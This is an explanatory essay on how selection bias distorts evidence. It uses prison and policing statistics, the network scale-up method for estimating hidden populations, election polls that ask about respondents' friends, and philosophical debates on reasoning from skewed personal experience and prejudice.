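| Burglars entering prison each year | 100 | 40 |
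| Average stay | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Burglars in prison on a given day | 200 | 60 |

Half of the burglars live in the district, but 77% of the burglars in prison come from it. The prison's records are accurate, and an official could rely on them to plan cells. But an official who used them to work out where burglars live would send even more patrols to the district. Those patrols would lead to more arrests there, so the next count would seem to confirm the decision.

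Real prison counts raise the same problem. At the end of 2023, the imprisonment rate was 1,862 per 100,000 for Black men and boys and 341 for white men and boys, a ratio of about 5.5. These figures can't show how much of the gap comes from differences in offending and how much from policing, charging or sentencing.

In the 2023 YouGov survey, 46% of Americans said Black people are more likely than white people to go to prison for equivalent crimes, and 35% said the two are equally likely to. A table of prisoners can't show which view is right, because that requires comparing people who committed equivalent crimes, including those who never went to prison.

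### The dispute over police records

Records from an earlier stage don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo studied what researchers can learn from records of police stops. These records include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and didn't stop. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds than white people, the two groups in the records are not comparable.

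An invented example shows how this can hide discrimination. Police officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians. In each group, 100 people behave threateningly, and the officers stop all of them. They also stop 300 Black pedestrians and 100 white ones on weak suspicion.

| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for threatening behavior | 100 | 100 |
| Officers use force in | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
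| Stops on weak suspicion | 300 | 100 |
| Officers use force in | 24 (8%) | 2 (2%) |
| All stops | 400 | 200 |
| Officers use force in | 44 (11%) | 22 (11%) |

Officers used force against twice as many Black pedestrians, and in the weaker stops they used it against them at four times the rate. A researcher who compared all stops would miss both differences and might conclude that race made no difference, because officers used force in 11% of stops for both groups. The average for Black pedestrians is that low because it includes many extra stops of people who posed no threat.

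Knox, Lowe and Mummolo derived a formula for this bias and reanalyzed records of stops by the New York police. They concluded that the usual method can greatly underestimate racial bias in the use of force, or miss it altogether. Their corrected estimates depend on how many stops were discriminatory, which the records don't contain, so a researcher has to assume a figure or take one from another source.

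Johann Gaebler, William Cai and colleagues argued in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022) that the problem isn't always so serious. A researcher can still measure discrimination in a later decision if the records contain everything relevant that influenced it. In the example, a researcher who knew which pedestrians were threatening could compare the weaker stops with each other and find the difference between 8% and 2%. Gaebler and colleagues applied their argument to prosecutors' decisions to charge people after an arrest. Prosecutors often decide from a written file, so a researcher with the same file may know nearly everything they knew.

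Knox, Lowe and Mummolo doubt that this condition holds for policing. Officers on the street react to tone of voice, movement and much else that forms don't record, and officers who use force often fill in the forms themselves. The two sides are also partly answering different questions, because even a perfect comparison of similar stops leaves out the harm that comes from making more stops. If the officers in the example had stopped only 100 Black pedestrians on weak suspicion, they would have used force against 16 fewer people, even with no change in how they behaved once a stop began. Gaebler and colleagues' method can be sound for studying charging decisions and still miss much of the discrimination a person experiences from the first stop onward.

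### People missing from prison counts and household surveys

Some differences between states' official figures come from how governments organize prisons. Six states, for example, combine their prisons and jails, so their prisoner counts include people awaiting trial. In Delaware, one of the six, only about half of the 4,954 people in the combined system at the end of 2022 were serving sentences of more than a year, compared with 96% of prisoners nationwide. Comparing Delaware's total with that of a state that runs separate jails would make Delaware look much more punitive than it is.

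The effect on national figures is small, because the six states together hold about 2% of the country's prisoners. The tables of offenses avoid most of the problem by including only people sentenced to more than a year. The same rule leaves out most people in jail in the other 44 states.

Many official figures on education, work and income also leave out prisoners, because they come from surveys of households. In *Invisible Men* (2012), the sociologist Becky Pettit added people in prisons and jails to the usual survey data and found that the share of young Black men who had not finished high school was about 40% higher than in the survey data alone.

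The correction is so large because young men who leave school early are much more likely than others to go to prison. Suppose that of 100 young men, 20 didn't finish high school, and ten are in prison, including seven of those 20. A household survey reaches the other 90 and finds 13 who didn't finish, or 14%, when the true share is 20%. If five more of those 13 then went to prison, the survey would find eight out of 85, or 9%. The dropout rate would seem to have fallen, even though the same 20 men still hadn't finished high school.

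Imprisonment rates have fallen since Pettit did her calculations, so the distortion is probably smaller now. It is still much larger for some groups than for others. At the end of 2023, 3.8% of Black men aged 30 to 34 were serving prison sentences, compared with 0.7% of white men of the same age. A household survey that leaves out prisoners will therefore tend to understate the gap in schooling or employment between the two groups.

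## Estimating a population rate from reports about acquaintances

In the town where 100 of 1,000 adults have been to prison, each former prisoner knows 15 other former prisoners and each remaining resident knows five, so nobody's acquaintances include former prisoners at the true rate of 10%. If a researcher asks every adult how many former prisoners they know, the answers add up to 6,000 (100 × 15 + 900 × 5). If she also learns that 60 people know each former prisoner, she can divide 6,000 by 60 to get the correct number of former prisoners, 100.

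*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2016) bases its estimates on this kind of accounting. Each report of knowing a former prisoner is about a particular person, so the number of reports people make must equal the number made about former prisoners, however unevenly the reports are spread. The researcher doesn't need to ask everyone, since a random tenth of the residents would give her about 600 reports, which she could multiply by ten to estimate the total.

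She needs to choose those residents at random. If she interviewed only people on the barber's street, she would get far too many reports. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) mentions a study that interviewed only Florida residents and got an unusually high estimate of how many people had HIV.

### The network scale-up method

It is usually hard to find out how many people know each member of a group. The *network scale-up method* avoids the problem by assuming that members of the group have as many acquaintances as anyone else, and that all those acquaintances know they belong to it. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues developed the idea after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when they asked residents how many people they knew who had died. On these assumptions, a group's share of everyone's acquaintances equals its share of the population:

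size of group = population × (group members known to respondents / respondents' total acquaintances)

Few people can say how many acquaintances they have. In 1998, Peter Killworth, Bernard and their colleagues estimated the number for each respondent by asking about groups of known size, such as people with a certain first name:

acquaintances = population × (members of known groups the respondent knows / total size of those groups)

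Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone who knew two people named Nicole. There were 358,000 Nicoles among 280 million Americans, so this person knew one in every 179,000 Nicoles. If the person knew the same share of all Americans, they had about 1,560 acquaintances. A single name gives only a rough estimate, since knowing a third Nicole would raise it to about 2,350. Researchers therefore combine the answers for many groups.

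### Counting men in prison without prison records

Researchers can test the method on prisoners by comparing its estimate with official records. Respondents in the 1998 and 1999 telephone survey knew an average of 1.0 men in prison, and Zheng and colleagues estimated that each respondent had an average of 750 acquaintances. Multiplying 1.0/750 by the population of 280 million gives an estimate of about 370,000 men in prison.

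The true number was more than three times as high. *Prisoners in 1998* (Beck and Mumola, 1999) gives the number of men in state and federal prisons as 1,162,885 at the end of 1997 and 1,217,592 at the end of 1998. Both dates were just before a round of interviews. *Prisoners in 1999* (Beck, 2000) gives 1,276,053 for the end of 1999.

Chance can't explain a gap this large, even though contact with prisoners is very uneven. Uneven contact makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If 1,370 people knew an average of 1.0 prisoners each and contact were even, the average would have a margin of error of about 5%. With contact as uneven as in the survey, the margin is about 13%, which gives a range of roughly 325,000 to 420,000 men.

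The estimate is too low mainly because the method's assumptions don't hold for prisoners. People report fewer prisoners because prisoners have small networks, the survey's two-year contact rule excludes some prisoners whom respondents know, and some acquaintances don't know that a man is in prison.

The estimate also depends heavily on which groups researchers use to measure network size. An earlier analysis of the same survey put the average network at 290 people instead of 750. With that figure, the method gives about 970,000 men in prison, which is much closer to the official count.

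But the closer answer probably comes from two errors that partly cancel out. Zheng and colleagues found that when one name was four times as common as another, people reported only about twice as many acquaintances with it. They suggest that people remember everyone they have met with a rare name, such as Ulysses, but forget some of those with a common name, such as Michael. Common names therefore make networks look too small, which raises the estimate for every other group. Zheng and colleagues got their higher figure for network size by relying on three rarer names (Jacqueline, Christina and Nicole).

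### Correcting the estimate

Feehan and Salganik show that three factors account for the whole difference between the basic scale-up estimate and the true size of a group, provided that nobody reports a member who isn't one:

true size = basic estimate / (frame ratio × degree ratio × true positive rate)

| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Frame ratio | How many people eligible for the survey the average eligible person knows, divided by how many the average member of the whole population knows |
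| Degree ratio | How many eligible people the average group member knows, divided by how many the average eligible person knows |
| True positive rate | Share of the links between eligible people and group members that respondents report |

In the imaginary town, all adults are eligible, so the frame ratio is 1. Former prisoners know 60 people each and the average adult knows 96, so the degree ratio is 0.625. If everyone reports correctly, the basic method gives 6,000/96,000 × 1,000, or 62.5 former prisoners. Dividing by the degree ratio gives 100. If people knew about only half of the former prisoners among their acquaintances, the basic estimate would fall to about 31, and the researcher would also have to divide by a true positive rate of 0.5.

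For American men in prison, the three factors would have to multiply to about 0.31. If the frame ratio is 1, prisoners might have known half as many people outside as other Americans did, with 63% of those people reporting them. Or they might have known two thirds as many, with 47% reporting them. We can't use the survey to distinguish between these explanations, because it contains no interviews with prisoners.

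Feehan and Salganik therefore recommend also interviewing members of the hidden group where possible. Interviewers can ask a drug user how many widowers he knows, and then how many of them know that he injects drugs. Repeating these questions for several groups gives an estimate of how many people in the population would report him as a drug user. In one of their simulations, which combined segregated networks with poor reporting, the basic method estimated that a group of 150 had about 50 members, while the corrected method gave 150 on average.

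The correction doesn't remove false reports, so the estimate will be too high if respondents wrongly believe that some of their acquaintances inject drugs. Group members may also misjudge what others know about them, or they may have acquaintances who know but won't tell an interviewer.

### How often acquaintances know

In a *game of contacts*, researchers ask members of a hidden group how many people they know with certain first names, and how many of those people know about their membership. *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation* describes such a study in Iran. The 163 participants who injected drugs knew 2,596 people with the chosen names, of whom 1,409 (54%) knew about the drug use. The share was 88% among acquaintances who also injected drugs and 40% among the rest. Someone who doesn't inject drugs and judges by what they have heard would therefore miss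 more than half of the people they know who do.

The share varies a good deal between groups and places. The table adds figures from *A review of methods to estimate the visibility factor for bias correction*, Laga and colleagues, and a 2021 survey in the Chinese city of Taiyuan described in *Further Exploring the Public Health Implications of the Network Scale-Up Method*.

| Hidden group | Share of acquaintances who knew |
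|---|---|
| People who inject drugs, Taiyuan | 88% |
| Heavy drug users, Curitiba, Brazil | 76% |
| People who inject drugs, Iran | 54% |
| People with HIV (relatives only) | 49% |
| Female sex workers, Iran | 45% |

The Taiyuan study also found that drug users knew an average of 66 people, compared with 124 for the general population, a degree ratio of about 0.54. Multiplying this ratio by the 88% of acquaintances who knew about the drug use gives 0.47. A basic estimate would therefore have missed more than half of the city's drug users, much more because they knew few people than because they hid their drug use.

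Researchers can't safely borrow these corrections for another group. Dividing the estimate of 370,000 American men in prison by Taiyuan's 0.47 gives only about 790,000, and dividing by Iran's 54% gives about 690,000. Neither study's participants were cut off from their acquaintances the way prisoners are.

### How well the method works

Deaths are a good test of network methods because many countries register them and people usually hear when someone they know has died. *Estimating death rates in complex humanitarian emergencies using the network survival method* reports such a test in 27 Brazilian cities, where researchers asked more than 25,000 randomly chosen people about deaths among their acquaintances. The resulting estimates were close to the official death records. With samples of about 1,000 people, the estimates were 15% more accurate than those from the standard method, which asks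 people about their siblings.

This success may not carry over to traits that people hide. In 2010, the United Nations AIDS program and the World Health Organization classed the scale-up method as "under-development" because of its biases, though they noted that respondents don't have to reveal anything about themselves.

Better statistical models can solve only part of the problem. *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (Maltiel, Raftery and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that allows for uneven contact, hidden membership or both. Its estimates can improve greatly with outside information about how many of a member's acquaintances know that the person belongs to the group. Without that information, researchers may be unable to tell a small group whose membership is known to all acquaintances from a larger one whose membership is known to only half.

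Researchers are still working on the models. *Bayesian Modeling for Aggregated Relational Data* (2025) brings many of them into one framework, and *Evaluating Aggregated Relational Data Models with Simple Diagnostics* (2026) offers ways to check how well they fit the data. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a correct count. The best model by Zheng and colleagues described the spread of answers reasonably well, yet the basic method applied to the same survey missed about two thirds of the men in prison.

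Estimating network size remains difficult in practice. *Estimating the prevalence alcohol use disorder and relapse risks in Kermanshah Province*, a study in Iran, took a figure of 308 acquaintances per person from earlier research. If the true number were half that, the estimated number of alcohol users would double. *Survey-Based Estimation of Probe Group Sizes in the Network Scale-up Method* (2025), a case study from Jordan, uses the survey itself to estimate the sizes of the comparison groups, which could help in places that have no reliable count of, say, people with a certain name.

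*An Alternative to Crawlers* (2026) uses the method to estimate how common certain kinds of computer are in a peer-to-peer network, where computers connect directly to each other. Software can record a computer's connections exactly, so forgetting shouldn't be a problem. But the basic estimate assumes that computers of different kinds are connected more or less at random.

### Asking voters about their friends

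Pollsters have used a similar idea to predict elections, which produce an official result within days or weeks. For *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked Americans what percentage of their social contacts were likely to vote in the 2016 presidential election, and what percentage of those would vote for each candidate. Social contacts were adults the respondent had communicated with in the past month. The researchers asked more than 2,000 people in each of two polls, one by the research company GfK and one by the University of Southern California (USC), and compared the answers with respondents' own voting intentions.

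| | Result | GfK, own vote | GfK, contacts | USC, own vote | USC, contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 48.2% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Trump | 46.1% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 46.3% | 49.4% |
| Others | 5.7% | 10.6% | 6.1% | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| Average error (points) | | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The question about contacts had a smaller average error in both polls, mainly because it gave better estimates for minor candidates, but it was worse at predicting the gap between the two main candidates. Clinton won the popular vote by about two points, while answers about contacts put her ahead by 6.5 points in one poll and behind by almost four in the other.

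The question about contacts did better in the states. In the GfK poll, it correctly predicted the winner in nine of 11 swing states, compared with five for the question about people's own intentions. In the USC poll, it predicted eight, compared with seven. These numbers are small, and the polls averaged only 27 and 44 respondents per state. In a French poll of 1,003 voters in 2017, the question about contacts was more accurate on every measure in both rounds of the presidential election.

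Each answer covers many people, which can make estimates more precise. In the GfK poll, the standard error for Clinton's share fell from 1.22 to 0.78 points, about the same drop as from having two and a half times as many respondents. Respondents can also describe friends who never answer polls, but this won't bring people who refuse polls into the sample if they mostly know others who refuse. Galesic and colleagues warn that answers from an unrepresentative sample will probably give a biased result.

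The question can also work when there are many parties. In *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022) found that asking about contacts gave average errors of 1.26 points in the Netherlands and 1.41 in Sweden, compared with 1.45 and 2.20 for asking people about their own intentions. The largest error was for the Dutch Labor Party, which won 5.7% of the vote. Respondents thought 14% of their contacts would vote for it, while their own intentions implied 10%. The party lost most of its seats in the election, and the survey took place more than a month earlier, so some people may not have noticed that their friends were abandoning it.

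Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that questions about social circles can also help predict whether people will get vaccinated.

### When polls about friends fail

According to Galesic, asking people how their contacts would vote predicted the 2020 election better than asking how they would vote themselves, but it wrongly suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College. The question about contacts did worse in 2022. In a Marist College poll on the House of Representatives elections, voters' own intentions were split about evenly, but their answers about friends, family and coworkers put Republicans 12 points ahead. The lead was 16 points among people who said they would definitely vote.

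The statistician Andrew Gelman offers two possible explanations in *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024). Republicans may have been more open about their politics, which would give them a higher true positive rate, or they may have had larger circles of family and friends, which would give them a higher degree ratio. If people counted each Republican voter only 27% more often than each Democratic one, an evenly split electorate would look like a 56–44 Republican lead.

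In 2024, a French bettor won money on Trump after studying polls that asked people how their neighbors would vote. He also commissioned his own surveys but didn't publish them. Gelman thinks the bettor was partly lucky, because such polls have been wrong before. A reader's comment on Gelman's article gives the example of an October 2020 Fox News poll in which Biden led by 10 points on people's own votes, but respondents thought their neighbors favored Trump by 11.

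Gelman recommends adjusting such polls so that the respondents match the population, though he isn't sure of the best way to do it. Adjusting for age or education would not be enough if supporters of one party were more talkative than supporters of the other.

### What one person can do alone

A person who uses the scale-up method on their own acquaintances is running a survey with one respondent. With this method, 70% of Americans in the late 1990s would have estimated that the country had no men in prison, because they knew none. Someone who knew ten men in prison among 750 acquaintances would have estimated 3.7 million. Averaging many such answers gives a stable estimate, but one person can't tell how far their own answer is from it.

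Asking friends for their answers helps less than it seems to, because ten friends may all describe much the same part of the population.

Reweighting works better when a person knows how their sample was chosen. Suppose a prison tutor teaches all 40 people on one wing and 20 people chosen by lottery from a wing of 200. She learns that 24 of her students from the smaller wing and four from the larger have been in prison before. That is 28 of her 60 students, or 47%. But each student from the larger wing represents ten people, so she should count those four as 40. Her estimate for the two wings together is 64 out of 240, or 27%. This is still rough because she sampled only 20 people from the larger wing, but it no longer gives the smaller wing too much weight.

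The same approach can correct for sentence length when an observer knows how much longer some people stay than others. It fails if the tutor's students volunteered for her class, because she doesn't know how much more likely some prisoners were to sign up, and weighting her students by wing would not correct for that.

Most people don't know whether prisoners are over- or underrepresented among their acquaintances, or by how much. Suppose someone knows 600 adults, one of whom is in prison or jail, and wants to estimate the national rate. If they are twice as likely to know any given prisoner as any given other adult, the estimate is about 0.08%. If they are a twentieth as likely, it is about 3.2%, which is 40 times higher. Without outside information about whom they tend to meet, they shouldn't infer a national rate from knowing one prisoner.

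## When personal experience is good evidence about a population

Most people can't measure how unrepresentative their acquaintances are, but they still have to decide what to believe. Suppose a dentist knows nobody in prison, while a bus driver grew up in a neighborhood where 15 of the 50 men he knew best have been to prison. Both are right about the people they know, and philosophers ask what each may reasonably conclude about everyone else.

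The *requirement of total evidence*, a widely accepted principle, is that people should judge by everything relevant they know, including how their evidence reached them. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, gives the example of someone who sees a snake slithering toward them. Snakes often harm people, which is some reason to fear death, but the person would be mistaken to stop there, because they know it is a harmless corn snake. The dentist makes a similar mistake if she reasons from "I know nobody in prison" and forgets that she rarely meets people who go there.

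### Eddington's fishing net

In the standard example, from the astronomer Eddington's *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), a scientist casts a net into the sea, studies the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. If creatures smaller than that slip through the net, the catch would look the same however many of them there were, so it is no evidence that there are none.

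In Kotzen's version, a person catches one fish to find out whether a pond contains mostly large or mostly small fish. A large fish is evidence for "mostly large" if the net can hold both sizes, but not if it can hold only large fish. Many nets would hold large fish but let some of the small ones escape. Suppose that either 80% of the fish are large or 80% are small, and the person keeps casting until the net holds one fish.

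| Chance of holding a small fish, compared with a large one | A large fish favors "mostly large" by | A small fish favors "mostly small" by |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Half | 2.7 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| A tenth | 1.4 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Zero | 1 to 1 (no evidence) | Cannot happen |

If a net can never hold a small fish, its catch is no evidence about how common small fish are. If it sometimes can, catching a large fish is weaker evidence that large fish are common than it would usually be, and catching a small one is stronger evidence that small fish are common. The dentist could have met a prisoner's friend or hired someone who later went to prison, so her experience is still weak evidence that prisoners are rare, as the earlier Bayesian calculation found.

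Some philosophers say that failing to find something is evidence against it only when people would very probably have found it if it existed. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. According to Brewer, the missing evidence gives them a reason to investigate related assumptions. The dentist could use her experience in the same way, by asking why she knows no prisoners instead of concluding that there are few.

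### When the way of looking is itself evidence

Philosophers disagree about how to include the selection process in the calculation. Let E be the observation, I the information about how someone made it, and H₁ and H₂ two rival hypotheses. Kotzen attributes to the philosopher Elliott Sober the view that people should take the process as given. On that view, E favors H₁ when:

P(E | H₁ and I) > P(E | H₂ and I)

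This gives the right answer for Eddington's net. Kotzen argues that it fails when the process itself depends on which hypothesis is true, and proposes treating I as one more piece of evidence:

P(E and I | H₁) > P(E and I | H₂)

Suppose a company houses its visiting staff in a guarded compound in 80% of towns where many residents have been to prison, and in 10% of other towns. An engineer who knows this policy arrives in a new town, is housed in a compound and meets no former prisoners. Anyone housed in a compound would meet no former prisoners in either kind of town, so by Sober's rule her observation is no evidence of which kind she is in. By Kotzen's rule, her whole experience, including her placement in the compound, favors "many residents have been to prison" by 8 to 1, because the company was eight times as likely to use a compound in such a town as in any other.

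In Kotzen's example, a research assistant knows what is in the pond and hands over a wide-holed net only if most of the fish are large. He accepts that catching a large fish adds no further evidence once the person fishing has taken the choice of net into account. A defender of Sober's rule could therefore reach the same final belief by treating the choice of net as separate evidence.

The dispute is harder to settle when the process includes the observer's own survival. Someone who survives a firing squad seems to have good evidence that the shooters missed on purpose. But if the survivor takes "I am alive to observe this" as given, survival is certain whether or not the shooters meant to miss, so it isn't evidence either way. A bystander could still treat the survival as evidence, and Kotzen finds this difference implausible. His main target is a similar argument about whether the physical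 constants that make life possible are evidence of a designer.

For most personal samples, the two rules agree. The national imprisonment rate has little influence on where a dentist opens her practice, so she can treat how she meets people as given. The engineer's case differs because someone who knew about the town chose what she would see.

### Skewed experience through no fault of one's own

People can reason well from the evidence they have and still end up with a false belief. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly imagines a boy named Solomon who grows up in a small, isolated farming community. No woman there has shown a talent for abstract thinking, and the people around him say that women lack it, so he believes them. Later, at university, he meets women who clearly have it.

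Arpaly and the philosopher Miranda Fricker think Solomon did nothing wrong at first but is prejudiced if he keeps his belief once he is at the university. Begby disagrees in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*. A single talented woman would refute the belief that no woman can think abstractly, but stereotypes are usually claims about what is typical, like "ducks lay eggs," which is true even though male ducks don't. Solomon can believe that women are less talented on average and still expect to meet talented women at a university, because universities select for talent.

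Begby is right that the women's talent is weak evidence about women in general, but Solomon can also consider what share of the students are women. Suppose he thinks that 1% of women and 5% of men have the talent, and that the university admits everyone who has it and nobody else. Every woman he meets there will be talented whether he is right or the true figure is 5% for both sexes. But if he is right, only one student in six should be a woman, so he should seriously doubt his belief if half the students are women.

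Solomon's evidence from home may be biased too. If girls in his community get little schooling, he would have seen few signs of abstract thinking from them however talented they were. He can't fairly discount his evidence from the university because of selection and ignore the same problem in his village. If he discounts both, his belief rests mainly on what other people told him, and they may have been judging by the same village.

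Begby considers the objection that Solomon should look for better evidence, but replies that everyone relies on stereotypes they haven't checked, such as that used-car salesmen are dishonest. The objection is stronger against the dentist, because she could find an official count of prisoners in a few minutes. She can reasonably start out thinking that prison is rare, but has less excuse for still thinking so when she votes on a sentencing law.

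Begby develops the argument further in the 2021 book *Prejudice*. One example is Johnny, a boy who notices that the best math students in his class are boys and hears from adults that boys are better at math. In a 2023 review of the book, also titled *Prejudice*, Jorgensen accepts that such evidence can make a prejudiced belief reasonable, but denies that Johnny must count his classroom as evidence at all. People have limited attention, tend to give weak evidence too much weight, and find it hard to recover from early mistakes. They may therefore end up with more accurate beliefs if they ignore a tiny sample whose relevance they can't judge. This reply doesn't address what the adults told Johnny.

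Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, reports another reply from the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano, who thinks that prejudices are claims about a cause in a thing's nature ("sea turtles are long-lived") rather than claims about how common a trait is ("American barns are red"). Many sea turtles die young because predators and people kill them, so their deaths don't refute the claim. If so, Solomon would have to consider the history of women's exclusion from education, which gives another explanation for what he saw at home. Napolitano accepts that this doesn't prove that prejudice is always irrational.

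Begby and Vinten partly disagree about what "prejudice" means. Begby defines it as a negative stereotype about a group, while Vinten defends the ordinary view that a prejudiced person has also mishandled the evidence. Vinten cites an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly: someone who believes, on solid evidence, that men are more violent than women is prejudiced by Begby's definition, while someone who rejects that evidence because they dislike the conclusion is not. But changing the definition doesn't settle whether Solomon's belief is reasonable.

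In *Prejudice*, another review of the book, McKenna points out that even if a belief fits the believer's evidence, critics can fault it for being false or for coming from a source that usually misleads. By that standard, the dentist's impression is defective if her circle makes prison look far rarer than it is. Begby's argument is about whether she deserves blame for that impression, not whether anyone should rely on it.

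In Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), Begby argues that people can owe compensation for harm they caused through a justified false belief. An employer who rejected applicants because of such a belief might owe them something even if nobody could blame him for holding it.

### Accurate rates in the wrong place

Even a correct rate can mislead someone who applies it to the wrong cases. In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its *projectability*, which is how safely people can extend it to cases they haven't observed.

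Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives the example of Dalmatians in Britain. Suppose most of them are infertile because vets have spayed them. A woman asks a friend whether to have her Dalmatian spayed, and the friend looks up the figure and tells her not to bother, since the dog is probably infertile already. The figure is accurate, but it is high because other Dalmatians have had the operation she is considering.

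The bus driver would make a similar mistake if he concluded that his newborn son has a 30% chance of going to prison just because 30% of the men he grew up with have been. That share depends on policing, sentencing and the job market when those men were young. Black men born in 2001 face a much lower lifetime risk of imprisonment than those born in 1981, so applying the older group's rate to the younger group would have greatly overstated the risk.

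Emerick and Hildebrand, in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, argue for the stricter conclusion that nobody is justified in extending a social statistic to new cases until they can explain why it holds. Heated copper will expand tomorrow as it did yesterday, because physical laws explain the pattern. But if every man in a room happens to be a third son, nobody should expect the next man who walks in to be one too. Social patterns need special care because they change over time and people respond to how others classify them. For example, students may do badly because their teacher expects them to.

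This seems too strict for short-term predictions. If the share of people who return to a state's prisons within five years of release had stayed at about half for the past decade, officials could reasonably expect much the same from next year's releases without knowing exactly why. An explanation matters more for the bus driver's prediction, which covers decades in which laws and policing may change.

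Munton (2023) later argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that people can even have good reasons to neglect some base rates. Matching beliefs closely to the evidence helps people learn how things are, but it can stop them from learning what is possible. A teacher in the bus driver's old neighborhood might therefore set aside the 30% figure when thinking about what her students could achieve, though she would still need it to estimate how many of their fathers have been to prison.

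### The reference class problem

Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. Choosing which group's rate to use for a particular case is the *reference class problem*. In the New York study described earlier, 3% of white men and 20% of men in the poorer ZIP codes had been in jail by age 38. These figures aren't enough to estimate the risk for a white man from a poorer ZIP code, because they don't show how the rate varies by race within those ZIP codes.

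Jorgensen illustrates the problem with an imaginary exhibition where people toss painted objects, each with a fancy side and a plain side. Of 50 tosses so far, 20 landed fancy side up. Seven of the ten coins landed that way, but at most one of the nine green objects did. The next object is a green coin, so a spectator could put the chance that it lands fancy side up at 40%, 70% or 11%. Jorgensen answers that people may ignore any category they have no reason to think is predictive. An object's shape plausibly affects how it lands, while its color probably doesn't.

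By that test, the bus driver has good reason to pay attention to place. In the early 2010s, the national imprisonment rate was slightly more than half of Louisiana's and more than three times Maine's, and rates also differ within a single city.

A narrower group usually fits a person better, but it contains fewer people to learn from. Munton says in the interview, "The better your statistics get, in some ways the more useless they get." Suppose 20% of the men in one New York neighborhood have been in jail by age 38. The citywide figure of 13% is seven points too low for that neighborhood. A resident who estimated the local rate from 33 randomly chosen local men he knows of about that age would typically be off by the same amount. If he knew more than 33, his estimate would tend to be better than the citywide figure. But his estimate would settle near 20% however many neighbors he met, which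 is seven points too high for the whole city.

The bus driver's sample can support a similar local claim. If his 50 men were like a random sample from the neighborhood, the true share there would probably be between 17% and 43%. Even the low end is three times the 5.6% of American men who had been to prison by 2010. He is right that the national average doesn't describe his neighborhood, but he would be badly wrong to think that 30% of American men have been to prison.

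Jessica (2024), in *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, quotes the statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey on why these conclusions need different support. They divided inference into two parts, only the first of which is statistical. A geneticist who studies one race of fruit fly can draw statistical conclusions about that race. Extending them to all fruit flies may be wise, but it requires knowledge of how the races resemble each other. Likewise, the bus driver can use statistics to generalize from 50 men to his neighborhood, but not from there to the country, which would require knowing how his neighborhood compares with others.

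### What a few cases can establish

One well-established case can prove that something exists, however skewed the sample. If an official says that nobody in the county ever goes to jail over unpaid fines, and the bus driver's cousin did, the official is wrong. But the driver has to be right about why his cousin was jailed, and the cousin may not have mentioned another charge. One case also doesn't refute the claim that such jailings are rare.

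Experience can also show how something happens. Suppose a friend of the driver's went back to prison because he missed meetings with his parole officer, and he missed them because the last bus left before his shift ended. A table of prison admissions would include him among people who broke the conditions of their release, but it wouldn't show why he broke them. The driver has learned of a possible cause that researchers could look for in other cases, though he doesn't know how common it is. His friend may also have had other reasons for missing the meetings.

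This kind of knowledge also helps people judge whether a figure can be extended to new cases. A vet who has spayed hundreds of Dalmatians would see at once why the infertility figure doesn't apply to an unspayed dog. Similarly, a former prisoner may know that a sudden rise in returns to prison came from a change in parole rules rather than in behavior.

Finally, experience can give people reason to doubt a statistic. Suppose a city report claims that only 1% of the men in the bus driver's old neighborhood have been to prison. Of the 50 he knows, 15 have. For both figures to be right, he would have to be about 42 times as likely to know a local man who had been to prison as one who hadn't. That is possible if the 50 were members of a gang, but otherwise the report is probably wrong or its figure measures something else, such as the share of men in prison that day.

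The same test gives no reason to doubt the national figure of 5.6%. His 30% is consistent with that figure if he was only about seven times as likely to know any given American man who had been to prison as one who hadn't, and growing up in a neighborhood with a high imprisonment rate could easily explain this difference. His experience can therefore cast doubt on a claim about his own neighborhood without casting doubt on the national figure.

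Personal knowledge can also show whom a survey misses. For example, a mother may realize that a household survey won't reach her son in prison, but she can't tell from his case alone how large the survey's error is.

### When the same people behave differently

Two people can have different experiences even when they meet the same kinds of people. In Slate Star Codex's *Different Worlds*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares himself with a colleague who trained in the same program, under the same teachers, and treated similar patients with the same kinds of therapy. Her patients often had emotional meltdowns, while his calmly analyzed their problems.

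Alexander had concluded from his own patients that the textbooks were misleading about emotional breakthroughs. Then a supervisor who reviewed one of his sessions said he seemed uncomfortable with strong emotion. Alexander now suspects that patients sensed this and held back. He also found that patients who had been too emotional for other therapists were usually calm with him. This suggests that his manner affected them, and that he wasn't just getting calmer patients.

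He gives two other reasons why people can have such different experiences. One is that people live in social bubbles. He cites a figure that 46% of Americans are young-earth creationists, but thinks that none of his hundred closest friends, coworkers and acquaintances is one. The other is that people interpret ambiguous behavior differently, so one person sees an insult where another sees a friend in a hurry. He uses all three explanations to understand why some women in the technology industry tell him they face constant discrimination and others say they face none.

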